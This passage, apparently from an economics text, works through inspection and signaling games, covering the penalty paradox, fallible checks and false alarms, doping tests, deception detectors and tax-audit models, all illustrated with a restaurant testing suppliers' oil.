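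It matters that the receiver in the simple game either checks or does not, at the same cost each time. Suppose instead that the restaurant can do a few tests cheaply in quiet hours but pays more for each further one, so that at a check rate of ρ the last test costs 25ρ. With the penalty F at 60, it tests 40 per cent of cases, the last test costs 10, and 10 per cent of cases are bad, as before. With F at 160, the supplier is indifferent at a check rate of 0.2, where the last test costs only 5. The restaurant will keep testing at that rate even if only 5 per cent of cases are bad, so the higher penalty halves the cheating.

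A large enough change in payoffs can break the cycle of checking and cheating. A subsidy of 15 on good oil lowers the gain from cheating to 25 and raises the penalty, measured against honesty, to 75. The check rate falls to 25/100 = 0.25, and cheating stays at 10 per cent. A subsidy of more than 40 removes the gain from cheating, so nobody cheats and nobody needs to check. *Does Punishment Matter?* reworks Tsebelis's game using findings from criminal justice research, mostly British, and concludes that harsher punishment may affect offending after all. It also finds that crime prevention, such as incentives for people who obey the law, reduces offending more reliably than punishment does.

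Chiarini and Marzano's main objection is that the two players' payoffs are not independent. In their tax game, an evader who escapes an audit keeps the tax T. An evader who is caught pays the tax plus a fine of d times the tax, and the tax agency collects both. In the notation used here, G = T, F = dT and D = (1 + d)T, so the agency audits at the rate 1/(1 + d), and taxpayers evade at the rate C/((1 + d)T). With a tax of 100 and an audit cost of 10, doubling the fine from 50 to 100 per cent of the tax lowers both the audit rate, from 67 to 50 per cent, and the evasion rate, from 6.7 to 5 per cent.

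This shows that a larger fine can reduce cheating, but it does not contradict Tsebelis's reasoning. Evasion falls because a successful audit is now worth more to the agency, and he recommended changing the inspector's payoffs. The effect of a larger penalty therefore depends on whether the inspector receives it. Munich's transport company keeps the fines it collects, so a higher fine should reduce fare dodging there. If a caught supplier pays a fine to its trade association or loses other customers, the restaurant gets nothing, so the paradox holds and a larger penalty does not reduce cheating. Chiarini and Marzano found that in Italy, tougher penalties deterred tax evasion only if punishment was certain and the government could enforce it.

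Other critics questioned how many players the game has and how often they meet. In a published exchange, *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), Bianco argued that the players should meet repeatedly. Ordeshook argued that two players are too few and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Tsebelis defended his original analysis. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, took a middle position. They found that whether a player's own payoffs affect that player's behaviour in a mixed equilibrium depends on how the player is linked to others in the game.

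The size of the penalty can affect how often suppliers cheat when the receiver has a limited number of tests to share among them. Suppose the restaurant takes a delivery from each of two strategic suppliers every day but can test only one of them. With a penalty of 60, it needs to test each supplier on 40 per cent of days. That takes 0.8 tests a day, which is within its limit, and each supplier cheats 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 20, it would need to test each supplier on two days out of three, or 1.33 tests a day. Since it can do only one, both suppliers always cheat. Raising the penalty from 20 to 60 therefore cuts cheating from every delivery to one in ten, but raising it from 60 to 160 does not reduce cheating further. In this example, a penalty of 40 is the lowest at which one test a day is enough to deter both suppliers from always cheating.

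Adding players can also make the results less intuitive. Spengler (2014), in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, studied games between an inspector, a client who may offer a bribe and an official who may accept it. In one game, higher penalties for clients increased the probability of corruption. In another, a larger share of officials who report bribes also increased it. In the two-player game, by contrast, a larger share of honest senders leaves the overall cheating rate unchanged until the cutoff and then reduces it. Spengler's pilot laboratory experiment gave mixed results.

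Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered his critics with two further models. In one, both the police and the public have private information, and in the other, each has more than two strategies. In both, penalties again changed the behaviour of the police and not the amount of crime, so the paradox does not depend on players having only two choices and no private information. Penalties can still affect crime when test costs rise, capacity is limited or fines go to the inspector. Each of these conditions is common enough to be worth checking for before concluding that a penalty is useless.

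In *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, Andreozzi (2004) found that Tsebelis's own remedy can also backfire if the inspector commits to a check rate first. For longer games, Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, modelled one long-term inspector facing a changing population of potential offenders with limited rationality.

### When the receiver can refuse the deal

When the restaurant could refuse the deal, it tested at beliefs between 0.2 and 0.9 and did not buy below 0.2. That calculation assumed a strategic type that always cheats, which fits a fraudster with no good oil to sell. A dealer who stocks both good and bad oil can choose honesty when cheating is not profitable.

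The payoffs are the same as before, so an honest deal is still worth 50 more to the restaurant than refusing. If the restaurant refuses, the supplier loses the profit on the sale, whichever oil it would have sent.

Suppose the restaurant knows that the supplier is strategic. It tests 40 per cent of cases and accepts the rest untested, and the supplier cheats 10 per cent of the time. Accepting without a test is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, and testing is worth 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35. Both are better than refusing, which is worth 0, so this is an equilibrium. The restaurant buys even though it knows the supplier is strategic, so there is no longer a lower cutoff. The restaurant gets the same 35 at every belief up to 0.9 that the supplier is honest, because the strategic supplier adjusts its cheating to keep the overall rate at 10 per cent.

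| Belief in honesty λ | Against a fraudster who can only cheat | Against a dealer who can choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Refuse: 0 | Test 40 per cent: 35 |
| 0.5 | Test every case: 15 | Test 40 per cent: 35 |
| 0.8 | Test every case: 30 | Test 40 per cent: 35 |
| 0.95 | Accept without testing: 42.5 | Accept without testing: 42.5 |

The value of testing differs between the two columns because the prospect of a test makes most cases good when the dealer can choose. Against a fraudster, a test can only sort good cases from bad ones, which is not worth paying for when nearly all are bad. But if a test costs more than about 33, the price at which the two cutoffs met, the restaurant would rather refuse than test at the break-even cheating rate. It then buys without testing above a belief of ⅔ and refuses below it, since an untested strategic supplier always cheats.

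Even with cheap tests, there is a second equilibrium at beliefs of 0.2 or less. The restaurant refuses to buy because it expects a strategic supplier to send cheap oil, and the supplier plans to send cheap oil because it does not expect a sale. Neither can gain by changing alone. If the restaurant bought a case and tested it, it would find good oil at most one time in five, which would not cover the price of the test. If the supplier switched to good oil, the restaurant would still refuse it. The restaurant gives up 35 and the supplier gives up its profit.

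When the share of honest suppliers is above 0.2, this mutual refusal cannot happen, because testing is better than refusing even if every strategic supplier cheats. The restaurant buys, and the strategic supplier has to take into account that it may be tested.

Below 0.2, mutual refusal is fragile if the supplier chooses the oil only after the restaurant has agreed to take delivery. Suppose the restaurant occasionally agrees to a deal by mistake. Given its suspicions, buying untested would cost it at least 70 on average and testing at most 10, so it would probably test in most of these cases. A supplier who expected that would send good oil, which would give the restaurant a reason to buy. But if the supplier has to fill the bottles before it knows whether the restaurant will buy, and cannot sell the good oil elsewhere, cheap oil saves it money every time the restaurant refuses. Occasional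 tests are then not enough to make it honest, and the refusal can last.

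## When the check rate falls gradually with trust, and when checks can miss

In the equilibrium so far, the restaurant tests 40 per cent of cases when its belief that the supplier is honest is below 0.9, and none when it is above. This sudden drop depends on every test costing the same and every strategic supplier gaining the same from cheating. If either the cost or the gain varies widely, the check rate falls gradually as trust grows. The example also assumes that tests never miss cheating, and dropping that assumption can change the result more than varying the cost or the gain.

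### When receivers' costs differ

Suppose that many restaurants buy oil, and that the cost of a test varies between them from 0 to 50, with all amounts equally likely. Each restaurant knows its own cost, but suppliers know only the range. A restaurant tests if the expected saving, 100q, is greater than its cost. The share of restaurants that test is therefore

ρ = 100q/50 = 2q.

Strategic suppliers still gain 40 or lose 60, so they are indifferent when ρ = 0.4. That requires q = 0.2, and the strategic cheating rate is σ = 0.2/(1 − λ). This reaches 1 at λ = 0.8. Up to that belief, the check rate is 0.4. Above it, every strategic supplier cheats, so q = 1 − λ and the check rate is

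ρ = 2(1 − λ).

It is 0.2 at a belief of 0.9 and 0.1 at 0.95, and reaches zero only at complete trust.

Each restaurant still has a sharp cutoff, but the average check rate falls smoothly because the cutoffs differ. At beliefs below 0.8, the 40 per cent of restaurants with costs under 20 test every case, and the others test none. As trust rises further, the testers with the highest costs stop first. A restaurant with a cost of 15 stops at 0.85, and one with a cost of 5 stops at 0.95.

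The small private payoff differences that Harsanyi (1973) used in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* are too small to produce a visible slope. With costs between 9 and 11, the check rate falls from 0.4 to zero as belief rises from 0.902 to 0.91, which would look like a sudden drop in almost any data. The range of beliefs over which the check rate falls depends on how much costs vary relative to the value of detection, D.

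The check rate also depends on suppliers being unable to see each restaurant's testing cost. If they could, they would cheat restaurants with expensive tests more often, and each restaurant would test 40 per cent of cases while its belief was below its own cutoff of 1 − C/100. The average check rate would then start to fall at a belief of 0.5, and would be only 0.16 at 0.8.

A single receiver can produce the same curve if each further check costs more than the last. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) models an enforcer with rising costs, whose best level of enforcement increases smoothly with the amount of offending. If a restaurant's last test costs 50ρ, it tests until 50ρ = 100q, which again gives ρ = 2q. The only difference from the case where costs vary between restaurants is that every restaurant tests some of its cases, instead of some testing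 everything and others nothing.

The flat part of the curve comes from the sender's response. Lukyanov and Safaryan also spread receivers' private checking costs evenly, starting at zero, but their sender chooses what information to publish, not whether the proposal is good. In their model, the probability of inspecting is proportional to the value of learning the truth, so it has the same tent shape, with no flat part.

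### When senders' gains differ

Suppose every test costs 10 again, and a strategic supplier's gain from cheating is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 80, perhaps because some suppliers can buy cheap oil for less. Only the supplier knows its gain. The penalty is still 60.

Suppliers with the largest gains are the hardest to deter, so they cheat first. If a share σ of strategic suppliers cheat, the one on the margin between cheating and honesty has a gain of 80(1 − σ). The check rate must make that supplier indifferent, which gives

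ρ = 80(1 − σ) / (80(1 − σ) + 60).

The restaurant's payoffs have not changed, so the share of strategic suppliers who cheat is still σ = 0.1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0, one in ten strategic suppliers cheats, the marginal supplier gains 72 from cheating, and the check rate is 72/132 ≈ 0.55. At λ = 0.5, one in five cheats, the marginal gain is 64, and the check rate is 0.52. At λ = 0.8, half cheat, the marginal gain is 40, and the check rate is 0.40. At λ = 0.9, all strategic suppliers cheat, including those who gain almost nothing from it, and the check rate is zero.

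The check rate falls because greater trust changes which supplier is on the margin. Strategic suppliers still cheat more often as trust rises, but the additional cheats now have less to gain, so a lower check rate is enough to deter them.

The check rate falls smoothly to zero only if some strategic suppliers have almost nothing to gain from cheating. If gains ranged only from 38 to 42, the check rate would fall from 0.41 to 0.39 and then drop to zero once trust reached 0.9. Differences in the penalty have the same effect.

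If both costs and gains vary over the wide ranges above, the flat part and the sudden drop disappear. The table compares the check rates.

| Belief in honesty λ | Same cost (10) and gain (40) | Costs differ (0 to 50) | Gains differ (0 to 80) | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
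| 0.9 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |

### When a check can miss

Suppose that a test detects cheap oil with probability d and never condemns good oil. If it misses, the restaurant pays for the test and serves the bad oil anyway, and the supplier keeps its gain. A test now saves dD on a bad case instead of D, so the break-even cheating rate becomes

q* = C/(dD).

A supplier who cheats is caught with probability ρd. To deter it, this probability has to equal the old check rate, G/(G + F), so

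ρ* = G/(d(G + F)).

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same equilibrium for an inspector who also collects the fine, so D equals G + F.

With d = 0.8, the restaurant has to test half its cases to catch 40 per cent of cheating. The overall cheating rate rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent, the belief cutoff falls from 0.9 to 0.875, and the restaurant's average loss below the cutoff rises from 10 to 12.5 per case. The restaurant therefore uses an unreliable test more often while trust is low, but stops testing at a lower level of trust. A good result is also weaker evidence of honesty. In the earlier example, where the restaurant's belief that the supplier is honest starts at 0.6 and a strategic supplier cheats half the time, a good result raises that belief to 0.71 instead of 0.75.

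These formulas hold only under two conditions, which Kolokoltsov and colleagues state for their game. Checking a partner who is certain to cheat must be worth the cost (dD > C), and the certainty of being checked must deter cheating (dF > (1 − d)G). In the example, d must be above 0.1 for the first condition and above 0.4 for the second.

A test with d = 0.3 meets the first condition but not the second. Even if the restaurant tests every case, a strategic supplier gains 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 on average by cheating, so it always cheats. A test then saves the restaurant 30(1 − λ) on average and costs 10, so the restaurant tests every case when its belief λ is below ⅔ and none when it is above. Deming's all-or-none rule applies again because the cheating rate no longer depends on the check rate.

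Small changes in reliability near d = 0.4 can therefore change the restaurant's loss sharply. Against a supplier known to be strategic, the restaurant loses 71 per case if its test catches 39 per cent of cheating. It loses only about 24 if the test catches 41 per cent, because the supplier then cheats only a quarter of the time.

A larger penalty can have the same effect, which is another exception to the penalty paradox. With d = 0.3, testing every case deters cheating if the penalty F is above about 93. Raising F from 60 to 100 would cut a strategic supplier's cheating from every case to one in three, although the restaurant would have to test 95 per cent of cases.

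If a receiver can choose how thorough each check is, the best way to divide its effort depends on whether each extra unit of effort adds more or less to the chance of detection than the one before. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for one inspector and two inspectees. The inspector should put all its effort into one inspectee chosen at random if each extra unit adds more, and divide its effort between them if each adds less.

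### When a check can accuse an honest sender

A test may also condemn good oil. Let a be the probability that it does, and suppose that the supplier then pays the same penalty of 60 as a cheat. Honesty is now worth −ρaF instead of 0, and the check rate that makes a strategic supplier indifferent is

ρ* = G/(d(G + F) − aF).

With d = 0.8 and a = 0.1, the rate is 40/74, or 54 per cent, rather than 50 per cent, because false alarms make honesty less attractive.

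False alarms can also have the same effect as a cost of checking. Avenhaus's arms control model leaves out the cost of inspections. If inspections never raise a false alarm and detect violations often enough, the state always complies. But if false alarms hurt both sides, an inspector who was certain the state would comply would prefer not to inspect, which would give the state a reason to violate. The equilibrium is therefore mixed again.

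Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, reaches a similar conclusion about drug tests in sport. His enforcer sees a free but fallible test result and decides whether to punish the athlete. If the enforcer were sure that the athlete was clean, it would ignore every positive result as an error, and the athlete would then dope. Full compliance is therefore impossible if the test can produce both false positives and false negatives.

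His model has three equilibria. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of dopers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean athletes, the enforcer dislikes a wrong punishment as much as it values a right one, and the penalty is large enough to deter. In the "lenient" equilibrium, the enforcer punishes only some athletes who test positive, and athletes stay clean 89 per cent of the time. In the "draconian" one, it punishes everyone who tests positive and some who test negative, and athletes stay clean only 18 per cent of the time. In the "tyrannic" one, it punishes everybody and every athlete dopes. A more accurate test reduces doping in the lenient equilibrium but increases it in the draconian one.

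### Catching more lies or raising fewer false alarms

Many detectors can be made more sensitive, which catches more deception but raises more false alarms. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, ask which sensitivity setting leads to more truthful messages. In their model, a sender knows which of two states is true, sends the receiver a message about it and wants the receiver to guess the state wrong. A free detector examines every message and may raise an alarm.

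A detector is called aggressive if the share of lies it catches is larger than the share of truthful messages it lets pass without an alarm, and conservative if it is smaller. When the receiver has the same amount at stake in both states, and at beliefs where the equilibrium is unique, messages are truthful at least half the time with an aggressive detector and at most half the time with a conservative one.

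Two detectors show the size of the effect when the receiver is unsure enough to use the evidence. An aggressive detector that flags 90 per cent of lies and 30 per cent of truths leaves the receiver undecided after an alarm. Lies and truths must then be equally common among flagged messages, which requires three truths for every lie overall. A conservative detector that flags 70 per cent of lies and 10 per cent of truths leaves the receiver undecided when there is no alarm. It misses 30 per cent of lies and passes 90 per cent of truths, so lies and truths are equally common among unflagged messages only if there are three lies for every truth overall. Both detectors have a gap of 60 percentage points between their two rates, but 75 per cent of messages are truthful with the first and 25 per cent with the second.

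More truthful messages do not necessarily make the receiver better off. In numerical experiments by Pawlick and colleagues, receivers did best with a detector that produced false alarms and misses equally often. Senders also sometimes did better against a more accurate detector. In the study's example, the sender is a network's defender, who disguises decoy computers as real ones. An attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks every machine, but one with a good detector attacks less often, which spares some real machines.

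The advantage of aggressive detectors does not directly apply to the restaurant. If a false alarm costs an honest supplier 60, the restaurant has to use the aggressive test on 56 per cent of cases and the conservative one on 62.5 per cent. But a false alarm also makes the restaurant send back good oil worth 50 to it. With that loss included, the break-even cheating rate is about 24 per cent for the aggressive test and 20 per cent for the conservative one, so the conservative test leads to less cheating.

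### Which assumption fits which data

Check rates alone often cannot distinguish these explanations, but how often checks find cheating can help. The table shows both patterns, using the numbers above and assuming tests raise no false alarms.

| Assumption | Check rate as trust rises | Share of checks that find cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Same costs and gains | Flat, then a sudden drop to zero | 10 per cent up to the cutoff |
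| Receivers' costs differ | Flat, then a gradual decline | 20 per cent, then falling with the check rate |
| Senders' gains differ | Falls slowly, then quickly to zero | 10 per cent throughout |
| Checks miss one cheat in five | Flat at a higher rate, with an earlier drop | 10 per cent up to the cutoff |
| Checks miss seven cheats in ten | Every case, then none | Falls from 30 to 10 per cent |

You can't detect a modest miss rate from the share of checks that find a bad case. With d = 0.8, 12.5 per cent of cases are bad and checks catch four-fifths of them, so 10 per cent of checks find a bad case, the same as when d = 1. To estimate d, you need cases that passed a check and later turned out to be bad.

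A gradual decline may also come from measuring trust poorly. Suppose every restaurant has the same sharp cutoff at 0.9, but a researcher's trust score is wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. Between scores of 0.8 and 0.9, the average check rate falls along the line 2(1 − λ), as it does when costs differ. But the share of tests that find cheap oil stays at 10 per cent, whereas it would fall from 20 to 10 per cent if costs differed.

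Evidence from traffic stops in Texas does not fit the pattern expected from differing costs. Economic theories usually assume that each further search is less productive than the last, as Feigenberg and Miller (2020) note in *Racial Profiling Without Efficiency Gains*. If troopers differed mainly in how costly they found a search, those who searched more would go on to drivers they trusted more, and would find contraband in a smaller share of searches. The later version of the study, *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, reports that troopers' search rates were unrelated to the share of searches that found contraband. This could be because drivers respond to the risk of a search in a way that evens out the rate of carrying contraband, or because troopers cannot easily tell which drivers are carrying it, as Feigenberg and Miller suggest.

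## Checking a claim: how the message changes the belief

So far the supplier has decided what goes into the bottles. Many senders cannot choose the facts, but they know them before the receiver does and can misreport them. Suppose the supplier now buys oil in batches from a press. Each batch is good with probability π (pi), whatever the supplier does. The supplier tastes the batch, then calls it good or bad when offering it to the restaurant. The honest type always tells the truth. The strategic type may call a bad batch good, and σ is now the probability that it does.

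The amounts in the example stay the same, but they are now measured relative to a truthful report that nobody checks. If the supplier admits that a batch is bad, the restaurant buys it for frying at a lower price, which suits both sides. Passing off a bad batch as good gives both sides the same payoffs as sending cheap oil did.

### Why only the favourable claim is worth checking

Neither type of supplier has a reason to call a good batch bad, since that would only lower the price. The restaurant can therefore believe a supplier who says a batch is bad. Testing that batch would cost 10 and save nothing, so the net gain is −10 however little the restaurant trusts the supplier.

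To decide whether to test a batch that the supplier says is good, the restaurant needs to know how often such claims are false. That depends on how many suppliers would lie about a bad batch and how many batches are bad.

### The chance that a favourable claim is false

Suppose that 70 of every 100 batches are good, half of all suppliers are honest, and strategic suppliers lie about every bad batch. The restaurant hears "good" about the 70 good batches and about 15 of the 30 bad ones. So 15 of the 85 favourable claims, or 18 per cent, are false. In general, Bayes' rule gives

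q = (1 − π)(1 − λ)σ / [π + (1 − π)(1 − λ)σ].

q is still the chance that this supplier is cheating, but the restaurant now calculates it after hearing the supplier's claim. The restaurant should test when q is above the break-even rate q* = C/D, which is 10 per cent. The table gives q when strategic suppliers always lie about bad batches.

| Share of good batches π | q at λ = 0 | q at λ = 0.5 | q at λ = 0.8 | Belief cutoff |
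|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 64% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 18% | 8% | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0 |

The cutoff is easiest to find from the odds, meaning the number of false claims for each true one:

q/(1 − q) = (1 − π)(1 − λ)σ / π.

Setting σ to 1 and q to q*, and solving for λ, gives

λ* = 1 − [q*/(1 − q*)] · [π/(1 − π)].

The first bracket is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If half of all batches are good, the second bracket is 1 and the cutoff is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. If 70 per cent are good, the second bracket is 7/3 and the cutoff falls to 0.74. If 90 per cent are good, the second bracket is 9 and the cutoff is 0. Then, even if the supplier is certainly strategic and lies about every bad batch, only one claim in ten is false, so a test saves no more than it costs. With any trust in the supplier, the restaurant does better not to test. If π is above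 1 − q*, it never tests, whoever the supplier is.

A low share of good batches has the opposite effect. Suppose only one batch in ten is good and the strategic type always lies. When a supplier whom the restaurant trusts 95 per cent says a batch is good, there is a 31 per cent chance that the claim is false. The restaurant should test that supplier, although in the earlier game, where the cutoff was 0.9, it would not have tested a supplier it trusted this much.

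The chance q still falls steadily as λ rises, so the gain from checking crosses zero only once. The formula just changes where it crosses.

### What a claim reveals about the sender

When the supplier can choose whether to lie, the reasoning from the earlier game applies to favourable claims. Below the cutoff, the restaurant tests 40 per cent of them, because that rate makes a strategic supplier with a bad batch indifferent. The supplier lies just often enough to make one favourable claim in ten false:

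σ = [q*/(1 − q*)] · π / [(1 − π)(1 − λ)].

There are then nine true claims for every false one. If half of all batches are good, the restaurant hears 5.6 false claims per 100 batches, and if 70 per cent are good, it hears 7.8. The restaurant hears more lies when a larger share of batches is good, because the press can make more false claims at the same ratio.

The claim also changes the restaurant's belief about the supplier. Suppose λ is 0.6 and half of all batches are good, so a strategic supplier lies about 28 per cent of its bad batches. Hearing "good" lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.54, because strategic suppliers say it more often than honest ones. Hearing "bad" raises λ to about 0.68.

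If the restaurant then tests a batch the supplier called good and finds the claim true, its belief returns to exactly 0.6. Both types call a good batch good, so a true favourable claim is no evidence about the supplier's type. In the earlier game, a good test result raised λ because the supplier could have sent bad oil and had not, but here only admitting to a bad batch raises the belief above 0.6.

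### Habitual compliers and strategic taxpayers

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) used this structure to study American income tax in *The Tax Compliance Game*. Economists had usually asked how much a taxpayer would evade at a fixed chance of an audit. Graetz and colleagues made the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, a player that chooses whom to audit after reading the returns. IRS commissioner Roscoe Egger had estimated that the tax lost in the legal economy grew from $29 billion in 1973 to $87 billion in 1981, and he believed that fewer people were complying out of habit.

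The model has two kinds of taxpayer. *Habitual compliers* report their income correctly whatever the incentives, perhaps because they are wage earners with no opportunity to hide income. Strategic taxpayers weigh the gain from evasion against the risk. Income is either high or low, and π is the share of taxpayers whose income is actually low. Taxpayers want to appear poor, so the favourable claim is a report of low income. The IRS wants to maximise the tax and fines it collects, minus the cost of audits.

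The running example fits this game with the same numbers. People with high incomes owe 40 more in tax than people with low incomes, the fine is 60, and an audit costs 10. A tax evader gains 40 if not caught and loses 60 if caught, in which case the IRS collects both the tax and the fine, 100 in total.

The IRS never audits a report of high income. It audits 40 per cent of low reports if taxpayers are indifferent to risk, and fewer if they dislike risk, since a smaller chance of a fine is then enough to deter them. If too few taxpayers are strategic, it audits nobody. When 70 per cent of incomes are low, this happens if less than 26 per cent of taxpayers are strategic, which is the same cutoff as an honest share of 0.74.

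| Share of habitual compliers | Strategic high earners who evade | Evaders per 100 taxpayers | Audits per 100 taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 7.8 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 7.8 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 7.8 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 3 | 0 |

Below the cutoff, the share of habitual compliers affects how often each strategic taxpayer evades, but not the number of audits, the total amount of evasion or the government's revenue. Graetz and colleagues concluded that a decline in taxpayers' ethics would not explain a fall in compliance if enough people were already behaving strategically. They called this conclusion provocative and warned against basing policy on it. One reason for caution is that a growing number of strategic taxpayers could exhaust the audit budget, which the basic model treats as unlimited.

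The IRS carries out more audits when they become more expensive. Suppose all taxpayers are strategic and the cost of an audit doubles to 20. An audit is now worth its cost only if at least two in ten low reports are false, so the number of evaders per 100 taxpayers rises from 7.8 to 17.5. This produces more low reports, and the IRS still audits 40 per cent of them, so the number of audits rises from 31 to 35.

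A higher tax on high incomes reduces evasion. If the extra tax rises from 40 to 60 and the fine stays at 60, an audit recovers 120 from an evader instead of 100. Auditing is then worthwhile with fewer false reports, so the number of evaders falls from 7.8 to 6.4 per 100. But the IRS has to audit half of all low reports to keep it there.

A higher fine also reduces evasion, as in Chiarini and Marzano's tax game, because the IRS keeps the fine. When Graetz and colleagues instead assume that the agency values only the hidden income it discovers, the fine has no effect on evasion, which is the penalty paradox.

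### When honest taxpayers dread an audit

Audits cost taxpayers time and money even when they have done nothing wrong. Graetz and colleagues found that this cost lowers the audit rate and leaves evasion unchanged. If an audit costs every audited taxpayer 20, a caught evader loses 80 in all, and the IRS needs to audit only a third of low reports. By contrast, when an inaccurate test could condemn good oil, the penalty for honest suppliers raised the check rate. Audit costs have the opposite effect because a high earner who reports honestly is never audited, so the cost makes honesty more attractive to the people the IRS wants to deter, though it also falls on honest people with low incomes.

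If being audited costs taxpayers enough, honest people may even overstate their income. Pruzhansky (2004), in *Honesty in a Signaling Model of Tax Evasion*, analysed a similar game without habitual compliers. Suppose an audit costs a taxpayer 50 and the tax agency would audit at least 80 per cent of low reports. A person with a low income then does at least as well by reporting a high income and paying 40 in unnecessary tax. Everybody reports a high income, and the agency never has to carry out an audit. The threat of an audit is believable as long as the agency would put the chance that a low report was false at 10 per cent or more.

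Even a few habitual compliers rule out this equilibrium. Those with low incomes would still report low incomes, the agency would find these reports true, and it would stop auditing them.

Pruzhansky rejected the idea of an absolutely honest taxpayer. In his model, people get a moral reward from telling the truth but will lie if the gain is large enough. A reward worth 20 in the running example would halve the audit rate to (40 − 20)/100 = 0.2, because less auditing would make a high earner indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Evasion would stay the same, since it depends on the agency's payoffs. A stronger conscience in everyone therefore lowers the audit rate at once, whereas adding habitual compliers changes how often strategic taxpayers evade but doesn't change the audit rate until the cutoff.

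### When taxpayers choose how much to hide

With only two levels of income, a taxpayer decides whether to lie but not by how much, so a small drop in the audit rate can change behaviour sharply. If the IRS can audit only 39 per cent of low reports instead of 40, every strategic high earner evades. Erard and Feinstein (1994), in *Honesty and Evasion in the Tax Compliance Game*, let income take any value in a range and assumed that some taxpayers at every income are honest. Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998), in *Tax Compliance*, explain the 1994 model by starting with a version in which nobody is honest.

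Suppose the tax rate is 30 per cent, the penalty is twice the evaded tax, an audit costs $500, and the agency has an unlimited audit budget. Every dollar of hidden income that an audit uncovers brings in 30 cents of tax and 60 cents of penalty, so an audit pays for itself if it uncovers $556. In the equilibrium that Andreoni and colleagues concentrate on, every taxpayer, rich or poor, hides exactly that amount. If taxpayers hid more, the agency would audit them all, and if they hid less, it would audit nobody.

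To keep taxpayers hiding $556, the agency has to audit lower reports slightly more often than higher ones. Its audit rate is just under a third for most reports and drops to zero for the highest. If it audited a third of all reports, whatever income they stated, a taxpayer would gain 30 cents on each hidden dollar two times in three and lose 60 cents one time in three, and so would not care how much to hide.

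This version is unrealistic in two ways. The agency can work out everybody's true income before it audits anyone, by adding $556 to each report. The model also has many other equilibria, in which large groups of taxpayers report the same income and nobody reports the incomes in between, which doesn't happen in real tax returns.

Adding honest taxpayers at every income solves both problems. Someone now truthfully reports each income, so there are no gaps, and nearly all the equilibria with large groups disappear, though a group may remain at the very bottom of the range. Each report could come from an honest person with that income or a dishonest person with a higher one, and the agency cannot tell which without an audit.

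Honest taxpayers also change how much the dishonest ones hide. If everyone who makes a given report is dishonest, an audit breaks even when each of them hides the $556 calculated above. If half of them are honest, the dishonest half must each hide $1,111. In the simple game, strategic suppliers cheated more often when more suppliers were honest, and here dishonest taxpayers hide more when more taxpayers are honest. The amount depends on how many people have each income, so it can now differ between taxpayers.

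The agency's audit rate depends on reported income. The agency does not audit the highest reports, because few people earn much more than those amounts. Starting somewhere in the middle of the range, the audit rate rises smoothly as reported income falls.

| | Graetz and colleagues | Erard and Feinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Income | High or low | Any amount in a range |
| What a dishonest taxpayer chooses | Whether to report a low income | How much income to hide |
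| Audit rule | One rate for all low reports, none for high ones | Rate rises as reported income falls, none for the highest reports |
| Audit budget | Unlimited | Fixed |
| Effect of honest taxpayers | Dishonest ones evade more often, with no change in audits until the cutoff | Most other equilibria disappear, and the agency cannot infer true income from a report |

Andreoni and colleagues point out that honest taxpayers hardly change the form of the solution when there are only two incomes, but change it a great deal when there are many. They also correct a detail in the 1994 article, which had suggested that risk-averse taxpayers might hide different amounts even if nobody was honest. In that case they would all have to hide the same amount, because otherwise the agency would not be indifferent about auditing them.

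The evidence Andreoni and colleagues cite is consistent with a mixture of honest and dishonest taxpayers. A 1988 programme of intensive audits of randomly chosen returns found that about 40 per cent of American households had underpaid, 53 per cent had paid correctly and 7 per cent had overpaid. On average, these random audits added $289 each, while ordinary audits, which the IRS chose mainly by the contents of the returns, added more than $5,500. So what a taxpayer reports is useful for deciding whom to audit.

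It is less clear that taxpayers respond to the audit rule as the models require. They would have to know the rule or guess it correctly, but most tax agencies try hard to keep it secret. In surveys cited by Andreoni and colleagues, many taxpayers had only a rough idea of their chance of an audit, and most had little idea how it changes with the income they report.

### When the receiver can check only part of a claim

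Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and commits the sender to nothing. Without honest types or checks, the supplier's claims would be cheap talk and would give the buyer no information, because a strategic supplier would call every batch good. The same holds whenever a seller always wants a sale and a buyer can only accept or refuse, because the seller would always send whichever message led to more sales.

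In *Checking Cheap Talk* (2025, revised March 2026), Ball and Gao show that a check can make a seller's message useful even though the check covers only part of what the buyer wants to know. In their model, a product has several features, each good or bad. The seller knows them all, and the buyer can check one for free before deciding. The seller's message can influence which feature the buyer checks.

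Suppose an oil has three features: flavour, freshness and origin. Each is good half the time, independently of the others, and each good feature is worth 30 to the restaurant. The price is 45. Without a message, the restaurant checks one feature at random and buys the oil if that feature is good. It buys half the time and gains 7.5 on average, counting the times it doesn't buy.

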